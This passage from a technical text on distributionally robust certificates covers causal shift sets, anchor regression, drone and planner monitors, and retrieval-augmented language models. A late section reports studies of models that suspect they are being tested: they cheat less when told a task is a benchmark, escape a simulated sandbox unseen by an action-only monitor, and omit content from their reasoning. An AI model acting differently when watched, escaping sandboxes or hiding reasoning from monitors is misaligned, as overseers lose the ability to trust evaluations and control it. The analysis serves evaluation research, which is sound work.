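|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 |
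| 10% | 0.14 |
| 25% | 0.43 |
| 40% | 0.97 |
| 49% | 2.06 |

Contamination can cause larger errors when there are many measurements. Taking the median of each one separately still has a breakdown point of 50%, but 10% contamination can shift all the medians at once. With 100 independent measurements, if each median shifts by 0.14 standard deviations, the total Euclidean error is 1.4 standard deviations. Better methods avoid this growth with dimension. A high breakdown point doesn't guarantee a small error, since even an estimator that always returns zero never breaks down.

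Blanchet and colleagues suggest that accuracy under a given amount of contamination may be a more general measure than the breakdown point. They cite a result by Chen and colleagues that an estimator with a proven error bound at contamination $\varepsilon$ also has a breakdown point of at least $\varepsilon$, if breakdown means exceeding that bound. A breakdown point alone does not provide such a bound.

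The classifier's 60% tolerance for padding has the same limitation. If half of the test set is padding and the reported error rate is 2%, the true rate is 4%, which still meets the 5% requirement. But a hospital that used the reported rate to decide how many staff it needs to correct mistakes would have half as many as it needs.

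## Shift sets built from causal structure

A radius limits how far a distribution may move, but not what may cause the movement. At a chi-square radius of 0.01, the worst shift for the running classifier makes every error 1.7 times as common. Errors on night-time images, on disputed diagnoses and on mislabelled records would all have to increase by the same factor, and correctly handled cases of each kind would have to become slightly rarer. It is hard to think of a change at a hospital that would do this. But a ball large enough to include realistic shifts also includes this one, so the certificate has to allow for it.

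Balls sized for sampling error have a similar problem. Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos (2023), in *Structured Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, note that a ball large enough to contain the true distribution may also contain several irrelevant ones. They address this by assuming that parts of the data are independent. With ten features and 10,000 cases, the Wasserstein radius was about 0.40, ignoring constants. If the features are independent, each one can have its own ball with a radius of about 0.01. If each ball contains its feature's true distribution with 99.5% confidence, the combined set contains $P$ with 95% confidence.

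Causal structure is more useful for deployment shift. The analyst lists the processes that produce the data and decides which of them could change.

### Mechanisms and interventions

A structural causal model writes each variable as a function of its direct causes and some random noise. Arrows from causes to effects turn the equations into a graph. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, use the example of a model that diagnoses a disease from a patient's age, whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test, and the result if there is one. The joint distribution is a product with one factor for each variable:

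$$P(\text{age})\;P(\text{disease}\mid\text{age})\;P(\text{order}\mid\text{age, disease})\;P(\text{result}\mid\text{order, disease}).$$

Each factor describes a mechanism. An intervention replaces one mechanism and leaves the others unchanged, so a hospital that starts testing more patients changes only the third factor. The test order is an input to the model, but this intervention also changes the distribution of outcomes given inputs, so it is not a covariate shift. For example, if doctors test everyone, an order no longer suggests disease.

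### Worst subpopulations for chosen variables

Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, let the analyst choose which variables $W$ may shift and which variables $Z$ must keep their distribution. The remaining variables respond to $W$ and $Z$ as before. The method then looks for the share $\beta$ of the population with the highest average loss, subject to taking the same share at every value of $Z$. If $\mu(W,Z)$ is the average loss given both sets of variables, the worst-case risk is

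$$E_P\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta\big(\mu(W,Z)\mid Z\big)\big].$$

This is the earlier cap on the likelihood ratio, applied separately at each value of $Z$.

Suppose the classifier from our running example uses a laboratory test that doctors order for some patients. When averaged, the error rates below match the earlier figures of 1% on easy cases and 11% on hard ones.

| Cases | Share tested | Error rate with test | Error rate without test |
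|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (90%) | 80% | 0.5% | 3% |
| Hard (10%) | 50% | 6% | 16% |

With $\beta=0.5$, the worst-case error depends on what the analyst allows to change.

| What may shift | Worst-case error |
|---|---|
| Anything | 4.0% |
| Difficulty and test ordering | 3.5% |
| Test ordering only | 2.95% |

The adversary reaches 3.5% by doubling the share of hard cases, which no testing policy could do. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.4 brings the unrestricted worst case to the 5% limit. If only test ordering can change, the error rate never reaches the limit, because even with no tests it is $0.9\times3\%+0.1\times16\%=4.3\%$.

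Subbaswamy and colleagues found the same kind of difference with a real diagnostic model. When they let all the inputs shift, the worst-case 60% of patients had a very different age distribution from the full sample. When they let only test ordering shift, the age distribution matched that of the full sample.

The result describes a real change in policy only if $Z$ includes enough of what doctors consider when they order tests. The method is also limited to situations that occur in the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that records from an emergency department can't show how a model would perform in intensive care, because some events there never occur in an emergency department.

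Choosing $\beta$ is still difficult. In a simulation by Thams and colleagues, doctors test 27% of healthy patients and 73% of sick ones. A subpopulation of 20% can therefore consist entirely of healthy patients who were tested and sick patients who were not. So a share that sounds moderate can correspond to a policy of testing every healthy patient and no sick ones.

### Bounded changes to one mechanism

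Thams and colleagues avoid this by describing the change with a few parameters. For a yes-or-no variable such as a test order, they add $\delta$ to the log-odds:

$$P_\delta(O=1\mid Z)=\sigma\big(\eta(Z)+\delta\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\eta(Z)$ is the current log-odds. A value of $\delta=-1$ divides the odds of a test by about 2.7 for every patient. The analyst can use separate parameters for sick and healthy patients and limit how far apart they may move, which rules out the absurd policy.

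Finding the worst $\delta$ exactly is hard when there are many parameters, because the expected loss can have several peaks. Thams and colleagues therefore use a second-order approximation around $\delta=0$. For a single shift in one variable it is

$$E_\delta[\ell]\approx E_P[\ell]+\delta\,E_P\big[\mathrm{cov}(\ell,O\mid Z)\big]+\tfrac12\delta^2\,E_P\big[\mathrm{cov}\big(\ell,(O-E[O\mid Z])^2\mid Z\big)\big].$$

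These quantities are all averages under $P$, so the analyst can estimate them from the test data without reweighting. With several parameters, standard software can find the approximation's maximum within a given distance of zero, even if the approximation has several peaks.

For the running classifier, the approximation is $2-0.61\delta+0.108\delta^2$ percent. At $\delta=-1$ it gives 2.7%, which matches the exact error rate. At $\delta=-4$ it gives 6.2%, but the exact rate is 4.1%, and no testing policy can raise the error rate above 4.3%. In other cases the approximation can be too low, so it can help find dangerous shifts but can't serve as a certificate. Thams and colleagues bound the approximation's error, but their bound depends on how the loss behaves under the shifted distributions.

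They tested the method on a network that predicts gender from photographs. They generated synthetic faces from attributes such as baldness and lipstick, so they could measure the true accuracy under any shift by generating faces under that shift. The shift had 31 parameters, each changing the log-odds of one attribute given its causes, and the parameter vector had a length of at most 2.

Over 100 simulated validation sets, the shifts found by the approximation reduced accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average. A direct search over reweighted data took 2.14 seconds, compared with 0.01 for the approximation, and found shifts that reduced accuracy by only 2.2 points. The search also predicted 82.1% accuracy under those shifts when the true accuracy was 88.9%, perhaps because it favoured shifts for which the reweighted estimate was noisy.

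The harmful shifts combined small changes. In a typical one, baldness among older women rose from 4.7% to 10.9%, and lipstick use among young women fell from 92.4% to 86.8%. This shift lowered accuracy more than any of 400 random shifts of the same length. When the limit was raised from 2 to 8, accuracy fell by an average of 23%.

The method requires records of the variables that shift. It can cover a change in how often people wear glasses, but not a new camera that makes the same faces look different.

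### Separate budgets for inputs and outcomes

An owner who has unlabelled deployment inputs can measure the covariate shift and needs a budget only for conditional shift. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* applies this idea to conformal prediction. It trains a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from deployment inputs, and the classifier's predicted odds give the likelihood ratio $w(x)$ up to a constant. The method weights each calibration score by this ratio and takes the weighted quantile at the raised level $g_\rho^{-1}(1-\alpha)$ used earlier for robust prediction sets. The radius $\rho$ now limits only how far the distribution of outcomes may shift at each input.

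For the classifier in the running example, suppose we see from the deployment inputs that hard cases have risen from 10% to 20%. Reweighting the test cases gives an error rate of 3%. With a chi-square radius of 0.01 for the conditional shift, the worst-case error rate is $0.03+\sqrt{0.01\times0.0291}\approx4.7\%$, which meets the requirement. The two shifts can have a joint chi-square divergence of 0.122, and a joint ball of that radius allows an error rate of up to 6.9%.

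The weights have to be accurate. The theorem lowers the coverage by about half of their average absolute error times the slope of $g_\rho$. For a 90% target and a radius of 0.01, weights that average 1 and are off by 0.1 on average can lower coverage by almost 6 percentage points. When there are many inputs, a second version of the method also models the scores. Its coverage loss depends on the product of the errors in the weights and the score model, so the loss can be small even if neither is very accurate.

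The split between inputs and outcomes needs no causal graph, but it may not match how the data change. A new testing policy would alter both parts, so an owner who knows that only the policy can change would do better to model the policy directly.

### Anchor regression

With the methods above, the analyst has to decide which mechanisms can change. Anchor regression instead estimates the likely directions of change from differences between groups in the training data. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) developed it in *Anchor regression* for linear models and squared error, so it doesn't apply to the error rate of the classifier in the running example.

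Suppose several hospitals contribute records, and a linear model predicts how long each patient will stay. The anchor $A$ identifies the hospital. More generally, an anchor is any variable that affects the others but isn't affected by them. Let $X$ be the inputs, $Y$ the outcome and $H$ any unrecorded variables, all measured from their averages, and let $U$ be the single vector that lists them all. The model assumes

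$$U=BU+\varepsilon+MA .$$

The matrix $B$ contains the causal effects among the variables, $\varepsilon$ is noise that doesn't depend on the hospital, and $M$ describes how the hospital raises or lowers each variable.

Solving these equations makes every variable a linear function of $\varepsilon+MA$. The prediction error $r=Y-b^\top X$ is therefore $w^\top\varepsilon+w^\top MA$ for some vector $w$ that depends on the coefficients $b$. At a new hospital, a different push $v$ replaces $MA$. Since the noise has mean zero, the expected squared error is

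$$E_v[r^2]=E\big[(w^\top\varepsilon)^2\big]+(w^\top v)^2 .$$

The first term is the variance of the errors within a hospital, which stays the same. The training data also show how much the average error varies between hospitals, which is $E[(w^\top MA)^2]$.

Now allow every push whose square, in any direction, is at most $\gamma$ times the average squared push in that direction among the training hospitals. Formally, the set is

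$$C^\gamma=\{v: vv^\top\preceq\gamma\,M\,E[AA^\top]\,M^\top\}.$$

For every $v$ in this set, $(w^\top v)^2$ is at most $\gamma$ times the between-hospital variance, and some $v$ reaches that limit. Therefore

$$\sup_{v\in C^\gamma}E_v[r^2]=\text{within-site variance}+\gamma\times\text{between-site variance}.$$

Anchor regression chooses the coefficients that minimize the right-hand side.

If the within-site variance is 1.0 and the between-site variance is 0.2, the worst-case squared error is $1.0+0.2\gamma$. At $\gamma=1$ this equals 1.2, the average error over the training hospitals, and at $\gamma=5$ it is 2.0. An owner who can accept an error of 3.0 can tolerate $\gamma=10$, which allows shifts about 3.2 times as large as the typical difference among those hospitals. A model with no between-site variance has the same worst-case error at every $\gamma$.

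The number $\gamma$ is thus a radius, but only in directions in which the training sites differ. If all the hospitals use the same scanner, no value of $\gamma$ protects against a change of scanner. Where the sites do differ, a push may act on the inputs, the outcome or the unrecorded variables, so the set can include conditional shifts.

The formula can also be interpreted without a causal model. If all the variables are jointly normal, setting $\gamma$ to a quantile of the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom makes the formula give the same quantile of the expected squared error across values of the anchor. For the 95% quantile, $\gamma$ is 3.84, so in the example the expected squared error would be at most 1.77 at 95% of sites drawn from the same population.

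### Ordinary and instrumental-variable regression on one scale

Anchor regression includes several familiar methods as special cases. At $\gamma=0$ it removes the differences between sites before fitting, and at $\gamma=1$ it is ordinary least squares. As $\gamma$ grows without limit, it approaches instrumental-variable regression, which uses only the variation caused by the anchor. If the anchor affects $Y$ only through $X$, instrumental-variable regression recovers the causal effect of $X$ on $Y$.

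Rothenhäusler and colleagues give an example in which $A$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, $X=A+H+\varepsilon_X$ and $Y=X+2H+\varepsilon_Y$, where $H$ and the noise terms each have variance 1. The best coefficient is $(4+\gamma)/(2+\gamma)$. The table shows the squared error when a fixed value replaces $A$ in the equation for $X$.

| Method | Coefficient | No push | Push of 1.8 | Push of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
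| Site differences removed ($\gamma=0$) | 2 | 3.0 | 6.2 | 28.0 |
| Ordinary least squares ($\gamma=1$) | 1.67 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 14.3 |
| Anchor regression ($\gamma=5$) | 1.29 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Instrumental variables ($\gamma\to\infty$) | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The causal coefficient, 1, gives the same error however far an intervention shifts $X$, but other coefficients give lower error when the shift is small or moderate. If $H$ shifts by $t$, however, the causal coefficient's squared error rises by $4t^2$, compared with only $1.8t^2$ for ordinary least squares. A causal model is therefore robust only to interventions that change neither its equation for $Y$ nor the unrecorded causes.

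To choose $\gamma$, Rothenhäusler and colleagues recommend cross-validation that holds out whole sites or periods. Like a radius estimated from past sites, this requires future differences to resemble past ones. They tried it on 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington, using the weather as input and the day as anchor. The best $\gamma$ for the 90% quantile of daily error was about 2, and it reduced that quantile by 10% compared with ordinary least squares. They found this value on the same held-out days they used to measure the gain, so the 10% may be slightly too high.

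### Shifts in new directions

Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, study what happens when deployment also shifts in directions that never varied in training. In their linear model, shifts act on the inputs, and unrecorded causes may affect both the inputs and the outcome. The training data determine the causal coefficients only along directions in which the inputs shifted. In any other direction, many coefficients fit the data equally well but imply different errors after a shift.

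In the example with a worst-case squared error of $1.0+0.2\gamma$, suppose another input never shifted in training. The model gives it a coefficient of 0.5, but its true causal coefficient $\beta$ could be anywhere between −1 and 1. A new shift in this input with a mean square of up to $\gamma'$ adds $\gamma'(\beta-0.5)^2$ to the worst-case error. With $\gamma=5$ and $\gamma'=0.4$, the worst-case error could be anywhere from 2.0 (if $\beta=0.5$) to 2.9 (if $\beta=-1$). More data from the same sites can't narrow this range.

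Kostin and colleagues judge a model by the upper end of the range. With a coefficient of $b$ in the new direction and a true coefficient of size at most $C$, the upper end is higher by

$$\gamma'\,(C+|b|)^2 .$$

When new shifts are large enough, the best model ignores that input by setting $b$ to zero. In the example this cuts the penalty from 0.9 to 0.4, although losing the input may raise the model's error when there is no shift. Even the best model's worst-case error grows in proportion to $\gamma'$. When new shifts are very small, ordinary anchor regression is close to the best achievable.

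The first experiment used simulated data with 15 inputs and seven environments, six of them shifted. When the test shifts followed directions seen in training, anchor regression's error levelled off while ordinary least squares' error kept rising. When the test shifts included two new directions, both errors rose steeply. The new method's error rose much more slowly and closely matched the theoretical lower bound. This mainly confirms the theory, since the simulation used the linear model with the least favourable coefficients, and the method was given the size of the new shifts.

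A test on gene activity in individual human cells is more informative. The task was to predict the activity of each of 28 genes from that of three related genes. The training data contained 10,691 unaltered cells and 20 cells in which an experiment had suppressed one of the three related genes. The test data contained cells with the same gene suppressed, cells with one of the other two suppressed, or a mixture.

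When all test cells had the same gene suppressed as in training, anchor regression and a related method did best. But both did worse than ordinary least squares when a third or more of the cells had a different gene suppressed. In those cases the new method did better than all three, and its advantage grew with the share of such cells. Protecting a model against familiar shifts can therefore make it do worse on new shifts than it would with no protection.

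### What the causal assumptions have to carry

Causal structure limited the classifier's error rate to 4.3% under any change in testing policy, without a radius. That limit relies on the error rates for tested and untested patients staying the same when the policy changes. Suppose doctors currently skip the test for easy cases with unusually clear symptoms, and nobody records those symptoms. Without the test, the error rate for the other easy cases might be 5% instead of 3%. If the hospital stopped testing altogether, the overall error rate would then be 5.7%, and the guarantee would fail.

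The owner can check this assumption because it is specific. They can hide tested patients' results, rerun the classifier and count the errors. Without deployment data, they cannot check in a similar way whether $Q$ lies within a chi-square radius of 0.01.

Other assumptions are harder to check. Anchor regression relies on linearity beyond the range of the training data. If the effect of a push on the prediction error grew with the square of the push, a $\gamma$ of 10 would multiply the between-site variance by 100, and the worst-case squared error would be 21 instead of 3.0. For new directions, Kostin and colleagues need the limit $C$ on the size of the causal coefficients. The analyst has to choose $C$ in advance and can't tell from the training data whether it is large enough.

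The graph also has to show correctly which mechanisms stay fixed. If an analyst models a change in how test orders depend on disease but leaves out age, the shifted distribution can have a different mix of patient ages, which a new testing policy wouldn't cause. Thams and colleagues warn that a worst-case figure can create false confidence if the chosen shifts miss important real ones. In the running example, a new strain of the disease could push the error rate far above 4.3% without any change in testing policy.

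## Certificates for robots and language models under shift

Engineers usually test a robot in a simulator first, so they know in advance that $Q$ will differ from $P$. Each case is a whole run, such as a flight, and an error can mean a crash. The formulas are the same as before, so whether a robot's certificate is meaningful depends mostly on how engineers chose its radius.

### A monitor for drones

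*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that predicts, partway through a flight, whether a drone will complete its task safely. In one test, the drone had to stay above a minimum height, avoid 14 obstacles and reach a goal area by time step 120. The monitor made its prediction at step 50.

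A logical formula expresses the requirement and gives each flight a margin, which is positive if the flight meets the requirement and negative if it doesn't. If the drone's closest approach to an obstacle's safety zone is 3 metres, the margin is 3.

A neural network trained on 200 simulated flights predicts the rest of each flight from its first 50 steps. For each of 500 calibration flights, the score is the predicted margin minus the actual one, so a high score means the network overestimated the margin. The monitor takes a high quantile of these scores as its threshold and subtracts it from the predicted margin of each new flight to get a lower bound. If the predicted margin is 12 and the threshold is 8, the lower bound is 4, so the monitor clears the flight.

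The target was 80% coverage, and the total variation radius for the single-drone task was 0.172. The robust quantile rule therefore sets the threshold at the 97.2% quantile. With the finite-sample correction, this is the 487th smallest of the 500 scores, compared with the 401st if no shift is allowed for.

Zhao and colleagues' theorem shows that the monitor wrongly clears at most 20% of all flights. If it clears only half of them, as many as 40% of the cleared flights could fail. The theorem therefore doesn't support their claim that a positive lower bound guarantees the flight at least an 80% probability of success.

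In the deployment flights, the drones had a reference speed of 5.9 instead of 6. Over 50 repetitions with 100 test flights each, the robust monitor's coverage was centred above 80%. In a second task, where a swarm of five drones also had to stay in contact with an observer on the ground, a monitor without the correction fell short of the target. Another version of the monitor bounds each part of the requirement at each moment, so an operator can see which part might fail. This version is more conservative, and in a separate example with a simulated aircraft it reached 80% coverage even without an allowance for shift.

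### Where the drones' radius came from

Zhao and colleagues estimated the radius from deployment data. They fitted one smooth density to the scores of 800 simulated flights and another to the scores of 500 deployment flights, then calculated the total variation distance between the two. They did this for three versions of the score and used the largest distance as the radius. For swarms of 5, 7 and 10 drones, the same method gave radii of 0.140, 0.077 and 0.145.

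They estimated the radius to validate the algorithms, and they say engineers may have to tune it in practice. An owner with 500 completed deployment flights wouldn't need a radius, because the 401st smallest score from those flights gives 80% coverage in deployment. The experiment is good evidence that the correction works when the radius is about right, but it doesn't show how to choose the radius before deployment.

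A small physical change can take up most of the total variation distance that a certificate tolerates. Slowing the drones by less than 2% produced a distance of 0.172, and at 0.2 the required quantile reaches 100%, which leaves the monitor with no guarantee. A certificate with a stricter target would have failed at a much smaller distance. The classifier in the running example tolerates a distance of only 0.03, and at 0.172 its worst-case error is 19.2%.

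### A planner that generates its own calibration data

The radius can be smaller if the centre is closer to the real distribution. In *When Environments Shift*, a simulated vehicle drives along a two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles, one of which comes towards it in its own lane. The vehicle measures how fast the obstacles drift sideways. A diffusion model then generates prediction errors typical of that sideways speed, and these serve as the calibration data. The radius only has to cover the gap between the generated errors and the real ones.

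The score for a run is the largest prediction error over all time steps, look-ahead times and obstacles, with each error divided by its usual size. One threshold therefore sets the size of the disc around each predicted position. If the usual error is 0.1 metres, the threshold is 2 and the shift radius adds 0.5 to the threshold, the disc extends 0.25 metres from its centre. With at least 90% probability, every disc contains the obstacle's true position throughout the run.

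At each step the planner searches for a path that is safe wherever the obstacles are within their discs. The vehicle drives the first part of that path, then the planner searches again. If the planner finds a safe path at every step, the vehicle avoids a collision with at least 90% probability. Larger discs leave fewer safe paths, and the theorem doesn't cover runs in which the planner fails to find one at some step.

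The test used ten environments in which the obstacles headed for increasingly different destinations. The diffusion model's training data came from only five of them. The table gives the results when the planner chose its whole path at the start.

| Source of calibration errors | Allowance for remaining shift | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original environment | None | Frequent safety violations |
| Diffusion model | None | Some safety violations |
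| Diffusion model | Radius estimated from deployment data | Near-perfect safety, 90% coverage met |
| Diffusion model | Radius from a formula | Near-perfect safety, 90% coverage met |

Replanning at every step reduced collisions even when the discs failed to contain the obstacles too often, so a low collision rate is weak evidence that the certificate's assumptions hold.

Both radii required data from the deployment conditions. The first came directly from deployment scores, and the formula for the second uses the diffusion model's error on a small held-out sample. For conditions with no data, the method uses samples from the most similar known conditions, which assumes that errors change smoothly between conditions. The paper states that the size of the shift cannot be determined without any prior knowledge.

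The formula is also flawed because it bounds the 2-Wasserstein distance, a root-mean-square distance, while adding the radius to the threshold is valid only if no score moves farther than the radius. Suppose 4% of scores rise by 5 units and the rest stay the same. The root-mean-square distance is $\sqrt{0.04\times25}=1$, but raising the threshold by 1 may still leave all of those scores above it, reducing coverage from 90% to 86%.

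The Lévy–Prokhorov rule gives a valid correction. If the 2-Wasserstein distance is at most $r$, no more than 4% of scores can move farther than $5r$, so the planner could use the 94% quantile and add $5r$. The formula also sets one constant to the largest value found among random samples, which may be lower than the true maximum. The formula's radius worked in these tests, but the proof doesn't establish its guarantee.

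The obstacles could also react to the vehicle, as other drivers would. The planner itself would then cause part of the shift, a problem the paper leaves for future work.

### A certificate for generated text

*C-RAG* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) certifies language model systems that retrieve related examples from a knowledge base and add them to the prompt. Its bound is almost the same as the Hellinger certificate of Weber and colleagues.

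The experiments used Llama-2-7b, a small model by current standards, on four datasets of short writing tasks, such as composing email subject lines and turning data into sentences. The loss was 1 minus ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference answer's wording appears in the same order in the model's answer. The certificates had 90% confidence and remained informative up to a Hellinger distance of 0.2. For example, if the loss has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the formula gives a worst-case mean loss of about 0.65 at that distance, ignoring sampling error. At the same distance, the worst-case error of the classifier in the running example would be 17%.

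Each certificate applies to prompts whose distribution is close to that of one dataset. Kang and colleagues created the shifts by reweighting test prompts from the same dataset, so they could use the weights to calculate how far each shift moved the distribution. The certificates held and were close to the measured losses, but the experiment did not measure how far real users' prompts are from the dataset.

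The derivation of the shifted bound limits only the average loss, but the bound is stated as though it applied to each new prompt. A model with a loss of 1 on half of the prompts and 0 on the rest has an average loss of 0.5, so its certificate could be only slightly above 0.5.

The choice of loss also limits the certificate. If the reference answer is "the restaurant is open" and the model's output is "the restaurant is not open", the loss is low because the wording is almost identical. The same theorem could bound the rate of false statements, but the owner would need calibration answers reliably labeled as true or false. The knowledge base also has to stay fixed, because replacing its documents can change the model's answer to the same prompt.

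### What a detector can rule out

An owner with some deployment prompts can at least check whether a radius is too small. The owner trains a detector to tell test inputs from deployment inputs, then measures its balanced accuracy $a$, the average of its accuracies on the two groups.

Let $A$ be the set of inputs that the detector labels as deployment. It is right about a share $Q(A)$ of deployment inputs and a share $1-P(A)$ of test inputs, so

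$$a=\tfrac12\big[Q(A)+1-P(A)\big],\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad Q(A)-P(A)=2a-1.$$

The total variation distance is at least this difference, so no certificate with a total variation radius below $2a-1$ applies. Balanced accuracy is necessary because, if 96% of the inputs are tests, a detector that labels every input as a test has 96% accuracy but only 50% balanced accuracy.

Standard inequalities between the divergences extend this to other measures. The table gives the balanced accuracy above which $Q$ must lie outside each ball.

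| Certificate | Radius | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Running example, total variation | 0.03 | 51.5% |
| Running example, Hellinger distance | 0.059 | 54.2% |
| Running example, KL | 0.0163 | 54.5% |
| Running example, chi-square | 0.046 | 55.4% |
| *C-RAG*, Hellinger distance | 0.2 | 64% |

A detector only slightly better than guessing can therefore rule out every ball over which the classifier in the running example meets its 5% limit. The detector's accuracy must be measured on new inputs, with an allowance for sampling error. If it is right about 560 of 1,000 new inputs from each source, its balanced accuracy is 56%, with a 95% lower limit of about 54.2%. The total variation distance is then at least 0.083, almost three times what the classifier tolerates.

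A detector, like grouping cases, can show that $Q$ is outside a ball but not that it is inside. A detector also doesn't show that the model fails. If every deployment prompt carries a later date, a detector can identify deployment prompts perfectly even though the date has no effect on the answers.

A detector that measured the drones' average speed could probably separate flights at 5.9 from flights at 6 very well, even though the score distributions were only 0.172 apart. The drones' certificate needs a radius only for the scores, so a detector would have to use the scores alone to rule out the certificate.

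### Models that suspect a test

A language model can itself act as such a detector. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, tests new models before release. According to its paper *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases in one test that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

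The 96% covers only test cases, so it isn't a classification accuracy. To bound the total variation distance between test and deployment from it, we also need the share $b$ of deployment cases in which the model has the same suspicion. The distance is then at least $|0.96-b|$. If $b$ is also 96%, the suspicion shows no difference between the two settings. If $b$ is 90%, the distance is at least 0.06, twice what the classifier in the running example tolerates. If $b$ is 10%, the distance is at least 0.86.

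A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters for a certificate only if it changes what the model does. peralice (2026) tested this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using a task with a tempting shortcut. When one added line told the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

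Both models faced the same shift in inputs, but it changed one model's behaviour far more than the other's. The total variation distance between the two sets of prompts is 1, because checking for the added line separates them perfectly. If an owner tested Fable 5.2 only with the line and then deployed it without the line, a certificate starting from the tested rate of 7% would need a total variation radius of at least 0.27 on outcomes to cover the true rate of 34%.

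Models can behave worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use, and all six had lower success rates in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of what the evaluation measured moved success rates substantially in opposite directions. So an owner who wants to know how a test changes behaviour should also consider what the model thinks the test is for.

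One way that suspecting a test could change a model's safety figure is by making the model refuse. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, describes tests in which models tried to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched only their actions. With the weakest protection, Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of episodes and escaped without an alarm in 45% of the others, or about 16% of all episodes. If it refused only because it suspected a test, and would otherwise have succeeded equally often, then without that suspicion the overall rate would be 45% with the same sandbox and monitor.

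One partial remedy is to look separately at the test cases in which the model showed no suspicion of being tested. Suppose the classifier in the running example were a language model that showed suspicion in 96% of the 10,000 cases. The other 400 cases could contain none of its 200 errors or all of them, which would be an error rate of 50%. If the owner counts the errors in those 400 cases and finds 8, the exact 95% limit on the error rate there is about 3.6%, which meets the requirement.

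This works only if deployment resembles those 400 cases and the model's written reasoning reveals its suspicions. The same tests found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to, though they still have difficulty doing this over tens of thousands of words. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's account, that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

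## Does choosing a radius remove the assumption or move it?

An ordinary certificate covers deployment only if $Q=P$, and a robust one covers it only if $Q$ lies in the ambiguity set. A sceptic can object that the owner has replaced one untestable claim about deployment with another. The objection is almost entirely right for the classifier in the running example with a ball on the joint distribution of inputs and labels, but it is weaker when the loss takes many values or when the owner knows what could change.

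### The case that it only moves

If $Q$ lies outside the set, the error rate may exceed the bound. Some guarantees, like the coverage theorem of Cauchois and colleagues, weaken gradually past the radius, but how much they weaken depends on the true divergence, which the owner doesn't know either.

As with the approval procedures discussed earlier, data from $P$ can't show whether $Q$ is in the set, because their distribution doesn't depend on $Q$. A test that uses only these data is equally likely to give a warning whether $Q$ is inside or outside the set.

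For error rates over a joint f-divergence ball, choosing a radius is also equivalent to choosing the maximum deployment error. A chi-square radius of 0.01 corresponds to a maximum of 3.4%, and a radius of 0.046 corresponds to 5%.

Membership in the ball is a stronger claim than the owner needs, because the risk bound can also hold for distributions outside it. The recalibrated scanner from the earlier example raised the error rate to 2.03% at most, yet its distribution lies outside every chi-square ball. *Rejoinder* (2020), part of a published discussion about learning treatment policies, quantifies the difference for sets built from a sample of the test population. Such a set generally has to be larger by a factor of the square root of the dimension to contain the target distribution than to bound the risk.

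The modeller must also choose the shape of the set. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) replaces "abstract divergence balls" with a set built from the covariate and conditional shifts that the modeller expects in the task. It follows Rahimian and Mehrotra's view that the shape should reflect how the modeller perceives the uncertainty. This is sensible, but the modeller's perception is also a judgment about $Q$.

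*Understanding Distributional Ambiguity via Non-robust Chance Constraint* (2019) calls the size of the set an "unavoidable headache" for the user, because its parameters aren't quantities that a business works with. It proposes deriving the radius from the amount of risk the user can tolerate. This makes the radius easier to interpret, but a user's risk tolerance is not evidence of how far $Q$ will move.

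### Weaker, but perhaps not weak enough

One reply is that assuming $Q$ lies within some radius of $P$ is at least weaker than assuming $Q=P$, which is the special case of radius zero. $Q=P$ is almost certainly false, because the mix of cases always changes a little, but the claim that $Q$ lies within 0.01 of $P$ might be true.

In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, the economist Charles Manski (2026) states his law of decreasing credibility as "the credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained". The law ranks assumptions but doesn't measure how credible each one is. Under it, assuming a chi-square radius of 0.02 is more credible than assuming 0.01, because the larger ball contains the smaller. It can't rank a chi-square ball against a Wasserstein ball if neither contains the other.

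Weakening the assumption may also make it barely more credible. Suppose the owner expects deployment to differ from the test data about as much as the re-collected image sets differed from the originals, a difference that implied a divergence of at least 0.1. Increasing the radius from 0 to 0.01 would raise the certified error rate from 2.25% to 3.7%, but $Q$ would still be outside the ball.

Manski's work on missing data shows how much the assumption contributes. If half of the outcomes are missing and the other half have a 2% error rate, the overall error rate lies between 1% and 51%. Analysts usually narrow this range by assuming that outcomes are missing at random, meaning that whether an outcome is missing is unrelated to its value. Before deployment every outcome is missing, so the range is 0 to 100%, and assuming $Q=P$ narrows it in the same way. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on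 Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) applies the same reasoning to AI predictions and warns that researchers who "solve" missing data with implausible assumptions mislead themselves and their audiences.

Without deployment data, nobody can refute the assumption that the deployment distribution lies in the ball, because the available data also fit assumptions that contradict it. Manski (2011), in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, calls such assumptions nonrefutable. An analyst can hold one forever and tell critics to prove it wrong. This isn't a logical error, but it gives others no reason to accept the assumption.

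### Reporting the whole curve

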